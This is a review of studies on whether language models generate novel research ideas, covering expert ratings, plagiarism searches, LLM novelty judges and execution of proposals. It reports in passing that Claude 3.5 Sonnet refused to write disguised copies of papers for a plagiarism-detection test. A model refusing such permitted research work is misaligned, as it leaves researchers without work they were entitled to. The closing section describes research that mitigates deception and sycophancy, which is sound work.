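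The leaders gave 4,451 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how interesting they found the ideas. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, although a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5. An idea can be new but too obscure to interest anyone, so interest isn't the same as novelty. The leaders tended to prefer projects with collaborators whose work was close to their own, so the ratings probably measure personal relevance as well. Only one person rated each idea, so agreement between raters can't be checked.

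These ratings have no human comparison, so Gu and Krenn added a small one. Seven experienced PhD students, with ten minutes per idea and no internet access, wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders in physics-related fields. The leaders rated the ideas without knowing the source of any of them. The average rating was 2.47 for the students' ideas, 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.58 for those of GPT-5.2, a much newer model. None of these differences was significant.

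Gu and Krenn call this comparison a sanity check. The baseline is weak because ten minutes is very little time and the models could draw on everything they had learned in training. Even so, the models did not clearly outperform it. The nearest equivalent in the Stanford study is the excitement score, where the AI ideas led by about a third of a standard deviation. A lead of the same relative size would be about half a point here, and the study would probably have detected it. With only six raters, this is far from certain, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the Stanford lead in excitement extends to physics.

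### A comparison that human work won

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions instead of full proposals. A research question states what to study without specifying a method. To obtain the human questions, they took recent computer-science papers in the most cited tenth of their subfield and used models to reconstruct the question behind each one. They then gave other models the main earlier works that each paper built on and asked for five questions.

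For 50 of these cases, two experts compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and chose the less obvious one, without knowing which was which. One expert chose the human question in 39 cases and GPT-5.5's in 7, with four ties. The other chose the human question in 28 and GPT-5.5's in 19, with three ties. The experts said that many of the model's questions looked like research gaps but were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. Language-model judges given the same pairs favoured GPT-5.5.

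This is useful evidence against a general claim that models produce more novel ideas, and it involves a far newer model than the Stanford study did. But the human win depends heavily on one of the two experts, the only one to show a clear preference, because the other's split of 28 to 19 could easily have arisen by chance. The experts agreed in 60 percent of cases, but given how often each chose the human side, they would have agreed in about half even if their choices were unrelated.

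The human side also had an advantage. Its questions had already led to published, well-cited papers, and the model that reconstructed them had information about what each paper had contributed, which GPT-5.5 lacked for its own questions. But a model had worded the questions on both sides, so the experts had fewer clues from writing style than with ordinary human text.

### Teams that test their own systems

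In several of these studies, the system's developers also ran the evaluation. Developers choose the topics, the examples in the prompt and when to stop improving the system, and each choice can favour the system without any dishonesty.

*Can large language models generate novel scientific ideas?* (2026) introduces AstroInsight, a system for astronomy based on large datasets. Human experts and models both rated its drafts above 3 out of 6 for novelty, around the middle of the scale. Its developers also report that its ideas matched or exceeded human ones in originality and feasibility on multiple topics. This agrees with the Stanford result on novelty, but the system may have done worse on other topics. The claim would be much stronger if an outside team chose the topics, repeated the comparison and got the same result.

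In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, experts set 11 research goals and rated the answers from Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes and refines hypotheses. They gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, and ranked it ahead of three other models. However, its average rank among the four systems was 2.36, and random ranking would give an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, this difference could easily be luck. The comparison also included no human ideas.

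Gu and Krenn reported a result that went against their own interests, which makes the rest of their study more credible. They had built a map of concepts to guide GPT-4 towards better ideas, but they also tested a simpler version that gave GPT-4 only paper titles, and group leaders rated its ideas just as highly. The average rating was 2.35 when the map supplied concepts that the team predicted would attract many citations, 2.45 with random concepts, and 2.41 with titles alone.

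The table compares the studies that set human ideas against those of models.

| Study | Raters | Human baseline | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 79 AI researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs | 49 researchers, one idea each, 5.5 hours on average | Their own | AI ideas more novel |
| Yang and colleagues | 15 ophthalmology experts | 35 ideas from three researchers | Existing models | No clear difference in overall score |
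| Gu and Krenn | Six research group leaders | 148 ideas from seven PhD students, ten minutes each | Their own | No clear difference in interest |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Two experts in the field | Questions behind well-cited papers | Existing models | Human questions less obvious |
| *Can large language models generate novel scientific ideas?* | Human experts, alongside model ratings | Human ideas on the same topics | Their own | AI ideas equal or better on multiple topics |

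The human baseline explains some of these differences. Human ideas did best where they came from work that had already succeeded. The *IdeaTaste* comparison with finished papers also used successful work as its baseline. But the models didn't always beat a weak baseline, since ideas that students wrote in ten minutes were competitive with theirs.

The studies also measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Non-obviousness is close to novelty, but a group leader's interest depends partly on the leader's own research, and a familiar idea with a good plan can get a high overall score. None of these comparisons repeats the Stanford test of novelty with similar numbers of idea writers and raters, so the finding still needs to be replicated in another field.

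A rating form may leave out important qualities. *When ChatGPT Writes Your Research Proposal*, which compares ChatGPT's proposals with human ones, suggests adding ethical approval and social responsibility to the task. A proposal for a clinical trial could score well on novelty, excitement and feasibility even though no ethics committee would approve it.

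## Checking ideas against the existing literature

Reviewers may give a proposal a high novelty score because they don't know the paper that already describes its method. To look for such papers, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to find the sources of 50 research documents written by AI systems. For 12 of the documents (24 percent), an expert found earlier work that the document seemed to copy or borrow from heavily, and the source authors agreed. The share rises to 36 percent if it includes claims that Gupta and Pruthi could not verify because they could not reach the source authors.

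### The experts' search

Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the Stanford team's published code. These proposals covered 12 topics in language technology that matched the experts' specialities, such as machine translation and formal proofs. Each topic had five proposals, and the expert chose three to examine. To save money, they generated 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000, which left about 138 distinct ideas instead of about 200.

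Two experts examined the other 14 documents, which were examples that developers had published to show what their systems could do. Four were proposals from the Stanford study, and ten were full papers by The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes up the results.

The experts looked only for sources from April 2024 or earlier, because the training data for the Stanford system's model ended then. They used the following scale.

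| Score | Match with earlier work | Documents | Verified with source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two closely related papers point for point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A significant part of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | The method is fairly similar to existing ones, but no small set of papers matches it exactly | 16 | – |
| 2 | The resemblance is very slight, and the proposal is mostly new | 14 | – |
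| 1 | The proposal is completely new | 2 | – |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the source papers' authors about each of these claims and adjusted the scores based on the replies. The published counts suggest that source authors assessed 18 documents, upheld a 4 or 5 for 12 of them, and lowered the other six to a 3 or 2. Since they rejected a third of the claims they assessed, some of the six unverified claims are probably wrong too. If two-thirds of those six are right, the total is 16 documents, or 32 percent.

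The 12 verified cases consist of two of the four Stanford examples, three of the ten AI Scientist papers, and seven of the 36 newly generated proposals (19 percent). These groups are too small to compare reliably, but the developers had apparently showcased copied work without noticing.

### A proposal and its source

One of the two Stanford examples, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", addresses the problem that language models often sound equally sure of right and wrong answers. The experts traced the proposal to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Its method compares several answers that a model gives to the same question and records how similar each pair is. If the answers mostly agree, the model is probably more certain.

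Lin and colleagues store the similarities in a weighted adjacency matrix, a table with one number for each pair of answers. The proposal uses a "resonance graph". A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a weighted adjacency matrix is the standard way to record how strong each line is, so the two terms describe the same object. Gupta and Pruthi matched every part of the proposed method to a part of the paper in this way and gave the proposal a 5. Lin and colleagues read the proposal and agreed.

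The Stanford reviewers hadn't noticed the match. The new vocabulary probably made it harder to find, since a search for "resonance" is unlikely to return a paper about adjacency matrices. A reader has to restate the method as plain operations before the resemblance becomes obvious.

The second pair that Gupta and Pruthi describe in detail is less clear-cut. "DualDiff", a paper by The AI Scientist, uses learned weights to combine the outputs of two diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The mechanism that sets the weights is identical to one in an earlier paper, *Switch Diffusion Transformer*. Another component is only closely analogous to its counterpart there, and the idea of training at several resolutions appears in a different paper. "DualDiff" still received a 5, and *Switch Diffusion Transformer*'s authors confirmed the score, though a 4 would have been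 just as defensible by the wording of the scale. Choosing a 5 over a 4 doesn't affect the 24 percent, because both scores count as plagiarism in the study, but it shows that "direct copy" covers looser matches than the name suggests.

### How much the 24 percent can show

The instructions strongly encouraged the experts to find copying. They recommended starting from the suspicion that a proposal was a rephrased version of existing research, stated the study's hypothesis, and added: "To support this thesis, please focus on identifying instances of strong plagiarism". Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that this may have biased the scores upwards. Checking with the source authors corrects some of the bias, but those authors may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's proposal.

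Letting the experts choose three proposals out of five could also have raised the rate, because an expert might pick the ones that looked familiar. The 12 topics had 60 new proposals in total. Even if none of the 24 unexamined proposals had a source, the seven verified cases would make up 12 percent of the 60.

Gupta and Pruthi regard their result as a probable lower bound on the true rate, because the experts had limited time and a single reader can't know every relevant paper. Chance adds uncertainty too. With 12 cases in 50 documents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent.

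A more serious gap is that the experts examined no human-written proposals, and the paper's limitations section doesn't discuss this. If the same experts had searched just as suspiciously for sources of the 49 human proposals from the Stanford study, they might have found sources for two or for twelve. The study therefore shows that AI-written proposals often repeat existing work, but not that they do so more often than human ones.

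One of the 50 human submissions that Si and colleagues collected turned out to be a paraphrase, so the human rate isn't zero. Of the 298 Stanford reviews, 80 linked to earlier papers, but that total doesn't show how the human and AI rates compare, because it combines both groups' ideas and a linked paper may overlap with only part of an idea.

An appendix to *IdeaTaste* provides part of the missing comparison. Zhong and colleagues checked both human papers and AI proposals for overlap with earlier literature, and the human papers restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the AI proposals did. Some of those papers continue the same group's previous work, which is normal in research, and a fair comparison would have to separate them from papers that present someone else's method as new. The result is still a good reason not to treat every overlap in an AI proposal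 as a fault peculiar to AI.

"Plagiarism" also implies something about how the overlap arose. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't involve disguise: models reproduce ideas from their training data without attribution because of how they generate text, whatever the user intends. Researchers have documented copied text well, but the paper's extension of this claim to copied ideas is more an expectation than a finding. The model may also have combined familiar techniques in an obvious way and arrived at the same method independently. A similarity score can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters for giving credit and for judging a model's creativity, but a student deciding whether to spend three months on the idea only needs to know that someone has already done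 it.

Newer systems may copy less, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) had six experts rate plans from five multi-step systems. Plans from the two best systems, based on Google's Co-Scientist and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. Those from a simpler system that repeatedly criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17. Saraogi and colleagues argue from this that well-designed systems can reduce plagiarism, but they acknowledge that they neither repeated the plagiarism search nor ran any similarity checks. Expert novelty ratings can miss copying, as when the Stanford reviewers overlooked a close match in the proposals they scored.

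### Automated searches

The Stanford system's filter compared each proposal with the closest papers it could find and removed only about 1 percent of proposals. For each proposal, the model searched Semantic Scholar until it had collected 100 papers or run ten searches. All the documents that scored 5 in Gupta and Pruthi's study had passed an automated check of this kind.

Such a filter can fail because the search doesn't find the source, or because the model is given the source and doesn't recognise the match. To separate these failures, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write a disguised proposal from each of 480 existing papers. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do this.) They then measured how many of the copies each method detected.

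| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The model compares the proposal with its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The model searches Semantic Scholar, then compares | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The model relies on its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they had the source, so most of the failures came from the search. If a model recognises the copy in 89 percent of the cases where it finds the source, Claude's overall rate of 51.3 percent implies that its search found the source about 58 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 77 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the copies.

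Gupta and Pruthi also tried two existing tools, OpenScholar and Turnitin, on 36 of the copies. OpenScholar searches a database of 45 million papers by meaning and keyword, and Turnitin is a commercial service that looks for matching text. Neither detected any of the 36. For the 12 verified documents from the expert study, OpenScholar listed the true source of one and Turnitin of none. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising, since the proposals had reworded their sources.

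These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The 480 papers came from the system's own literature searches, so Semantic Scholar was sure to contain them, and each copy had a single source. In one successful detection, GPT-4o had turned the paper *LongRecipe* into a proposal called "Contextual Horizons". Claude found that both described extending a model's input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), with one day of training on a single processor and 85 percent less computing. A proposal for a study that nobody has run wouldn't normally contain another paper's results, so a real case would offer fewer clues. However, the test allowed only half as many searches as the original filter, which may have lowered the rates somewhat.

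The test also included only copies, so a program that labelled every proposal as plagiarised would have scored 100 percent. The figures therefore don't show how often these methods would reject an original idea. Anyone who builds such a filter should test it on both known copies and proposals that experts have found to be new after a thorough literature search.

Wang and colleagues use a more demanding procedure with GPT-5.6, a much newer model. The model searches the web in up to three rounds for the idea's central question, its mechanism and technical synonyms for both. It then lists up to five of the closest papers, notes each one's main overlap with the idea and main difference from it, and scores the idea's novelty from 1 to 5. Its instructions list differences that normally don't count, such as a larger model, a similar dataset or new prompt wording. If the search finds few relevant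 papers, the model must report low confidence. Checking 900 ideas cost about $180 including trial runs, or roughly 20 cents per idea.

This procedure addresses several weaknesses of the earlier filter, particularly by searching for synonyms. To validate it, the team had three PhD students from its research group score 20 ideas on the same scale. The model's scores correlated at 0.50 with the students' average, while the students' scores correlated with one another at only 0.14 on average.

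The comparison between the model and people isn't equal, so it doesn't show that the model is better at this. An average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to agree with. With only 20 ideas, the correlation of 0.50 is also very imprecise. More importantly, the students and the model received the same papers, including five that GPT-5.6 had found on the web. If its search had missed an idea's true source, the students and the model would all have scored the idea without it. The test is therefore weak evidence about the search step, where most of the detections failed in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment.

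### Language-model judges

Many studies skip the search and have a language model score ideas directly. Si and colleagues tested whether several such judges could distinguish the ideas reviewers rated highest from those they rated lowest. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, was right 53.3 percent of the time, slightly below the 56.1 percent agreement among reviewers. The judge built into The AI Scientist scored 43.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Noise in the human ratings explains part of these low figures, and the test concerned the ideas' overall ratings more than their novelty.

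Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, specifically tested judgments of novelty, using RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas. They started with 6,410 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023, whose reviewers had scored novelty. They kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed and converted the average scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model then reduced each paper to a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. The judge receives this summary with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, and must score the idea's novelty and explain the score.

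The seven models tested gave plausible explanations. They largely agreed with the reviewers about what was already known, and they rarely made claims that the related papers didn't support. But their novelty scores were inaccurate. GPT-5 did best, with 17.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the five scores equal weight. The models mostly gave a 3 or a 4, and none of them gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it. This is a serious weakness, because the main purpose of a literature check is to find ideas that aren't new.

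The explanations may look more humanlike than they are. A language model merged the reviewers' comments into the reference explanation, and another model decided which points matched. Several versions of one matching point could also count as full coverage of the reviewers' arguments. *NovBench* (2026), which tests written assessments of papers' novelty, found that its automatic quality measures agreed with human preferences 78 percent of the time. That supports using such measures to compare written assessments, but RINoBench's results show that a good explanation can accompany a wrong score.

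Wang and colleagues have since run GPT-5.6 on the same 277 test ideas. Its best macro-F1 was 23.4, an improvement on GPT-5. Even with the relevant papers provided, its best accuracy was 33.6 percent, barely above the 31.4 percent it would have achieved by giving every idea a 3, the most common score.

The reference scores are a questionable standard, though, because ICLR reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together and had read finished papers with results. A model that correctly judged an unimportant idea to be original could therefore lose marks. The benchmark probably understates how well models judge novelty alone, but this doesn't fully explain why they never recognised the least novel ideas.

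Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They had language models generate hypotheses from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and invited the preprints' authors to rate them. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Three language models also rated the hypotheses, but none of them had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on novelty or any other quality.

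The team also tested whether automated methods could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. The methods included measures of unusual wording and of distance between embeddings, and all performed close to chance. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, a judge that could search the literature, was right 43 percent of the time. Judges often failed to pick a winner because they gave both hypotheses nearly the same middling score, so a result below 50 percent doesn't mean that the judge preferred the less novel hypothesis.

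Bao and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. It chose correctly in 69 percent of novelty comparisons in biology and 64 percent in social science. For comparison, conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61 percent of the time, although that is a different task. The trained model is useful for predicting what scientists will consider novel, but it couldn't learn from the ratings that an idea was old if the raters didn't know about the earlier paper.

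Some results are more favourable to model judges. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on which of two proposals was more original in 43 of 60 comparisons (about 72 percent). That is well above chance, but the comparisons came from only two annotators and left out ties. The result also conflicts with the test by Sinhahajari and colleagues, in which judges favoured GPT-5.5's research questions while experts favoured the human ones. A judge's accuracy on one set of ideas is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

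*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tests a novelty judge on 98 ideas from the Stanford study. Like the study by Wang and colleagues, it compares the judge with the reviewers' combined score but compares individual reviewers with one another. A fairer test would measure how well the judge and a single reviewer each predict the average score of the remaining reviewers.

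### How a benchmark produces a novelty score

Some benchmarks use a language-model judge to turn a large set of ideas into a single novelty score for each model. *IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2024) starts with 2,374 biomedical papers from 2024. For each paper, it gives a model the abstracts of the earlier works the paper cites and asks for three new ideas. GPT-4o then ranks these three and the paper's own idea by novelty, without being told which idea came from the paper.

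The score depends on the rank of the paper's idea. With n generated ideas, the score for one paper is:

(rank of the paper's idea − 1) ÷ n

If the paper's idea ranks third out of four, two of the three generated ideas rank above it, and the score is (3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The model's final score is the average over all papers. A score of 0 means the papers' ideas always ranked first, and 1 means they always ranked last. Random ranking would give 0.5.

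GPT-4o had the highest novelty score of the models tested, 0.766, when it received all the cited abstracts, which means that about 77 percent of its ideas ranked above the published ones for novelty. Its feasibility score was only 0.166. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the models can produce ideas at least as novel as those in the papers.

However, GPT-4o was also the judge, and it may have favoured ideas that resembled its own. It ranked the four ideas without searching for earlier work, so the score doesn't measure novelty relative to the literature. A model could copy the invented Echo Check method from its workshop paper, rename it and still outrank an original published idea. Knowing which papers the judge had access to would help readers decide whether to rely on a benchmark of this kind.

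### An order of checks

Starting with the checks that take the least effort makes sense, because a single convincing match can save an expert's time. A study that compares sources of ideas should apply the same steps to the human and AI ideas.

1. Decide which literature counts. To find out whether a model copied a paper, exclude papers published after its training data ended. To find out whether an idea is new today, include them. With the earlier cut-off, an idea that someone published last month still counts as new.

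2. Rewrite the method as a series of plain operations and remove any invented names. For the "resonance" proposal, this might be "collect several answers, measure how similar each pair is, and estimate uncertainty from the similarities". Search for those operations in the terms of neighbouring fields too. This step will still miss work whose vocabulary the searcher doesn't know.

3. Run an automated search with more than one search engine, and have a model compare the proposal with each of the closest papers. Read any match yourself, because the model may exaggerate the overlap. Finding nothing is weak evidence of novelty, since this method missed between 31 and 49 percent of deliberate copies in Gupta and Pruthi's test. It also can't find papers that the search engines don't include. A novelty score from a language model can help decide what to read first, but it shouldn't decide whether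 an idea is new.

4. Give the remaining proposals to specialists and ask them to look for a source. Assign the proposals instead of letting the specialists choose, and mix in human-written ones without identifying them. Ask for the searches they tried as well as the matches they found, so that a report of no match also takes some work. Specialists may still miss sources from outside their field.

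5. Send each serious match to the authors of the source paper. They know their method best and can correct a superficial comparison, as they apparently did for six documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study. But they can only assess the match they receive, and some won't reply.

6. Search again before starting the experiments and before publishing the results. Another group may have published the same idea in the meantime, and no search can find work that is still unpublished.

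## Carrying the ideas out and rating the results

An idea can pass every literature search and still fail when someone tries it. Si and colleagues therefore paid researchers to carry out proposals from their 2024 study. Experts had already rated each proposal, so the team could measure the *ideation-execution gap*, the change in an idea's ratings between the proposal and the finished study. Ratings of the AI ideas fell by one to two points out of ten, while ratings of the human ideas hardly changed, except for the overall score.

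### The Stanford execution study

The team signed up 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Each researcher named the topics they preferred, and the team randomly assigned them an idea on one of those topics without revealing its source. If the researchers had chosen their own ideas, they would probably have picked the ones that looked best. Of those who finished, 24 carried out an AI idea and 19 a human one.

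The people who carried out the ideas had three months and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could keep the project and publish it later, which several did. They had to follow the proposed method and could change only the details of the experiments. Each handed in the code and a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, or four to five per project.

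The table gives the average scores out of ten, counting each idea once.

| Score | Human ideas: proposal → finished study | Change | AI ideas: proposal → finished study | Change | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 1.83 |
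| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 1.35 |

The difference between the changes is statistically significant on all four scores (p = 0.025 for novelty and 0.004 or less for the others). This mostly reflects the AI ideas losing their initial lead, and doesn't prove that they turned out worse. On effectiveness, for example, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind, which adds up to the 1.83 in the table.

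The final scores don't settle which group was better. When the team counted each idea once, none of the differences between the finished studies was significant (p = 0.59 for novelty and between 0.17 and 0.27 for the rest). When it counted each review separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. Significance was easier to reach in this second analysis, both because it counted reviews separately and because it used one-sided tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. Before the study, Si and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the two groups' final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that 43 projects were too few to confirm it.

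Neither group did well, with overall scores of 3.97 and 3.41 out of ten. The proposal scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would succeed, since an idea's scores before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the AI proposals that most excited reviewers tended to become the less exciting studies.

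### Why the AI ideas fell further

One possible explanation, for which there is little evidence, is that the AI ideas happened to go to people who carried them out less well. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed its proposal, and the scores were almost the same (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas). The code was equally good. The researchers who worked on AI ideas had published a median of 11 papers, compared with 5 for those who worked on human ideas, and said they knew their topic slightly better. However, they spent less time on average (94 hours compared with 113), which might have hurt the AI ideas.

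Si and colleagues also checked whether the projects differed from the proposals. They list 56 changes to the human ideas and 74 to the AI ideas, or about three per project in each group. Most were routine, such as switching to a more suitable dataset or a newer model. Changes to the metrics were more common for AI ideas (13 versus 5).

One kind of change affected only AI ideas. In six of the 24, the researchers replaced the proposed human judges with software to save time and money. Under the proposal "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", for instance, native speakers and cultural experts would have rated a model's answers, a plan its reviewers found exciting. In the finished study a language model did the rating, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. Part of this fall in score is arguably fair, since a plan that is too slow or expensive to carry out within three months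 is a weak plan. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the result.

The more convincing explanation is that proposals have no results, so reviewers had to guess, and many assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the AI idea "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but might not make a paper at all otherwise. After execution, nearly every reviewer discussed the actual results. They noted that "Empathetic Cascading Networks" barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy, and that "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" needed a lot of computation. They also paid much more attention to missing comparisons and poorly chosen metrics.

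However, reviewers had to make the same guess about the human proposals, which kept their effectiveness score. So the assumption can explain the difference only if the AI methods failed more often than reviewers expected from reading the proposals. That would fit with the human writers having tried similar methods before and knowing roughly what works, but the study didn't test this.

The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because the method was the same before and after, and a disappointing experiment can't make a new method old. Perhaps a finished paper, which normally discusses related work, made overlap with earlier methods easier to see. Or perhaps reviewers who were disappointed by the results lowered all their scores. The second explanation has some support, since the overall score of the finished studies correlated strongly with all the separate scores, whereas the overall score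 of the proposals had almost no correlation with feasibility. The 1.05-point drop is a change in how novel reviewers judged the ideas to be, and it is weak evidence about whether the ideas were already in the literature.

### How much of the drop is regression to the mean

The team's analysis doesn't rule out another explanation, *regression to the mean*, in which scores that were high partly by luck tend to fall when new reviewers rate the same ideas.

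The executed AI ideas scored 6.00 for effectiveness as proposals, higher than the 5.47 average for the 49 automatically ranked AI ideas in the 2024 study. Random assignment may have produced this difference by chance. Researchers may also have been more likely to give up on unpromising ideas, although only one of the 23 who didn't finish said the idea was the reason, calling it too vague and infeasible.

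At most, regression to the mean could pull the executed ideas' scores back to the average of the full set, which would happen if the differences between ideas were pure noise. That assumption is extreme, but it is reasonable to test here because the scores before and after execution were so weakly related.

| Score | All AI ideas | Executed AI ideas | Head start | Drop after execution | Largest share regression could explain |
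|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.64 | 5.78 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 13% |
| Excitement | 5.19 | 5.65 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 26% |
| Effectiveness | 5.47 | 6.00 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 28% |
| Overall | 4.85 | 5.38 | 0.53 | 1.98 | 27% |

So regression can't explain most of the drop on any score, and it explains very little of the drop in novelty. Using the ideas that a researcher picked by hand as the reference gives nearly the same answer for effectiveness, since they averaged 5.55. The executed ideas would then have had no head start at all on novelty. (The averages for the full sets count each review once and those for the executed ideas count each idea once, so the second decimal place means little.)

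The comparison with the human ideas is less robust. The executed human ideas started below their group's average on effectiveness, at 4.83 compared with 5.13, so regression to the mean should have raised them by up to 0.30, but they fell by 0.05. Fully correcting both groups for this effect leaves a drop of 1.35 for the AI ideas and 0.35 for the human ideas, which reduces the difference between them from 1.83 to 1.00.

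The same correction reduces the difference from 1.84 to 1.23 for excitement and from 1.35 to 0.73 for the overall score, but only from 1.04 to 0.97 for novelty. Judging roughly from the published p-values, the difference in excitement would still be significant in a study of this size, and the difference in novelty would be borderline. The differences in effectiveness and overall score would probably fall just short of significance. The correction doesn't change the direction of the result, but the published figures for effectiveness and overall quality may be almost twice as large as they should be.

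### Letting software run the experiments

At the rates above, paying the 43 researchers to carry out the ideas cost roughly $115,000, not including computing or reviewing. If software could run the experiments, a team could test thousands of ideas and feed the results back to the model that proposed them.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for two problems in training language models. One is to train a small model from scratch as fast as possible, and the other is to improve a method for teaching an existing model to solve mathematics problems. One model proposes an idea in a few sentences, and a model then writes ten versions of the code changes in parallel. The system keeps the first version that fits into the existing program, runs the experiment and returns a score.

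Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, got valid results for over 90 percent of their own ideas on the first problem. But success depended partly on which model wrote the code. On the mathematics problem, 84 percent of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42 percent ran when GPT-5 did. A low score from an automated system may therefore be due to either a bad idea or a bad implementation.

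The team first used the scores to guide a search, without changing the models themselves. Each round, the model saw earlier ideas with their results. It spent part of its effort combining the successful ones and the rest proposing something different. After ten rounds, the best results were:

| Problem | Starting point | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
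| Training from scratch (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The search improved a lot on both starting points. In mathematics, it beat the best student in a Stanford graduate class by 0.6 points. That is a small lead over one student, particularly since the search could pick the best of 500 ideas on the same data it was scored on. On the other problem, where people had been competing on a public leaderboard, the human solution was about nine times faster.

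The winning mathematics idea also involved little conceptual novelty. Sonnet found that a simpler, standard version of the training method worked better here, then carefully tuned its settings. Sonnet's best score came from an idea the team's judge classified as tuning. In most other cases, the best results came from ideas that needed new code. A few of these ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. Si and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models can reach the research frontier.

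### What happens when a model trains on the results

In a second experiment, the team used the scores to train Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model with openly available weights. The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The reward for each idea was the result of testing it, or zero if its code failed.

The average reward rose during training, from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem. But the best idea in each round did not improve, and in research the best idea is usually the one that matters. Failed ideas kept even the improved average below the 0.480 that the unchanged starting program achieved. Much of the gain probably came from proposing ideas that didn't crash.

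Training also made the ideas much less diverse. On the problem of training a network from scratch, the model increasingly proposed the same two simple changes. One replaces the step that rescales numbers inside the network with a similar, older one. The other averages several saved versions of the network. These two changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round before training and 119 (93 percent) after 68 rounds. The model's written reasoning before each idea also became much shorter.

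For example, suppose a safe idea gives 50 percent accuracy every time, while an ambitious one gives 65 percent but its code works only one time in three. The ambitious idea averages about 22 percent, so training steers the model towards the safe one. A researcher who could try each idea several times and keep the best result would prefer the ambitious one.

In the experiment, ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, which fits this account. The team briefly tried penalising similar ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and showing the model its earlier attempts, but saw no clear gains in the first few rounds. The experiment trained only one model with one algorithm, so such training may not always narrow ideas. But it shows that the average can rise while variety collapses, so anyone who trains a model this way should also report the best result and count the distinct ideas.

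### When automated researchers beat human ideas

The strongest evidence in favour of the models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper covers ten well-known alignment failures, which are ways AI systems fail to behave as people intend, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model to reduce the problem. They read the literature, proposed methods, ran them and saw one another's scores.

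For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and the team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

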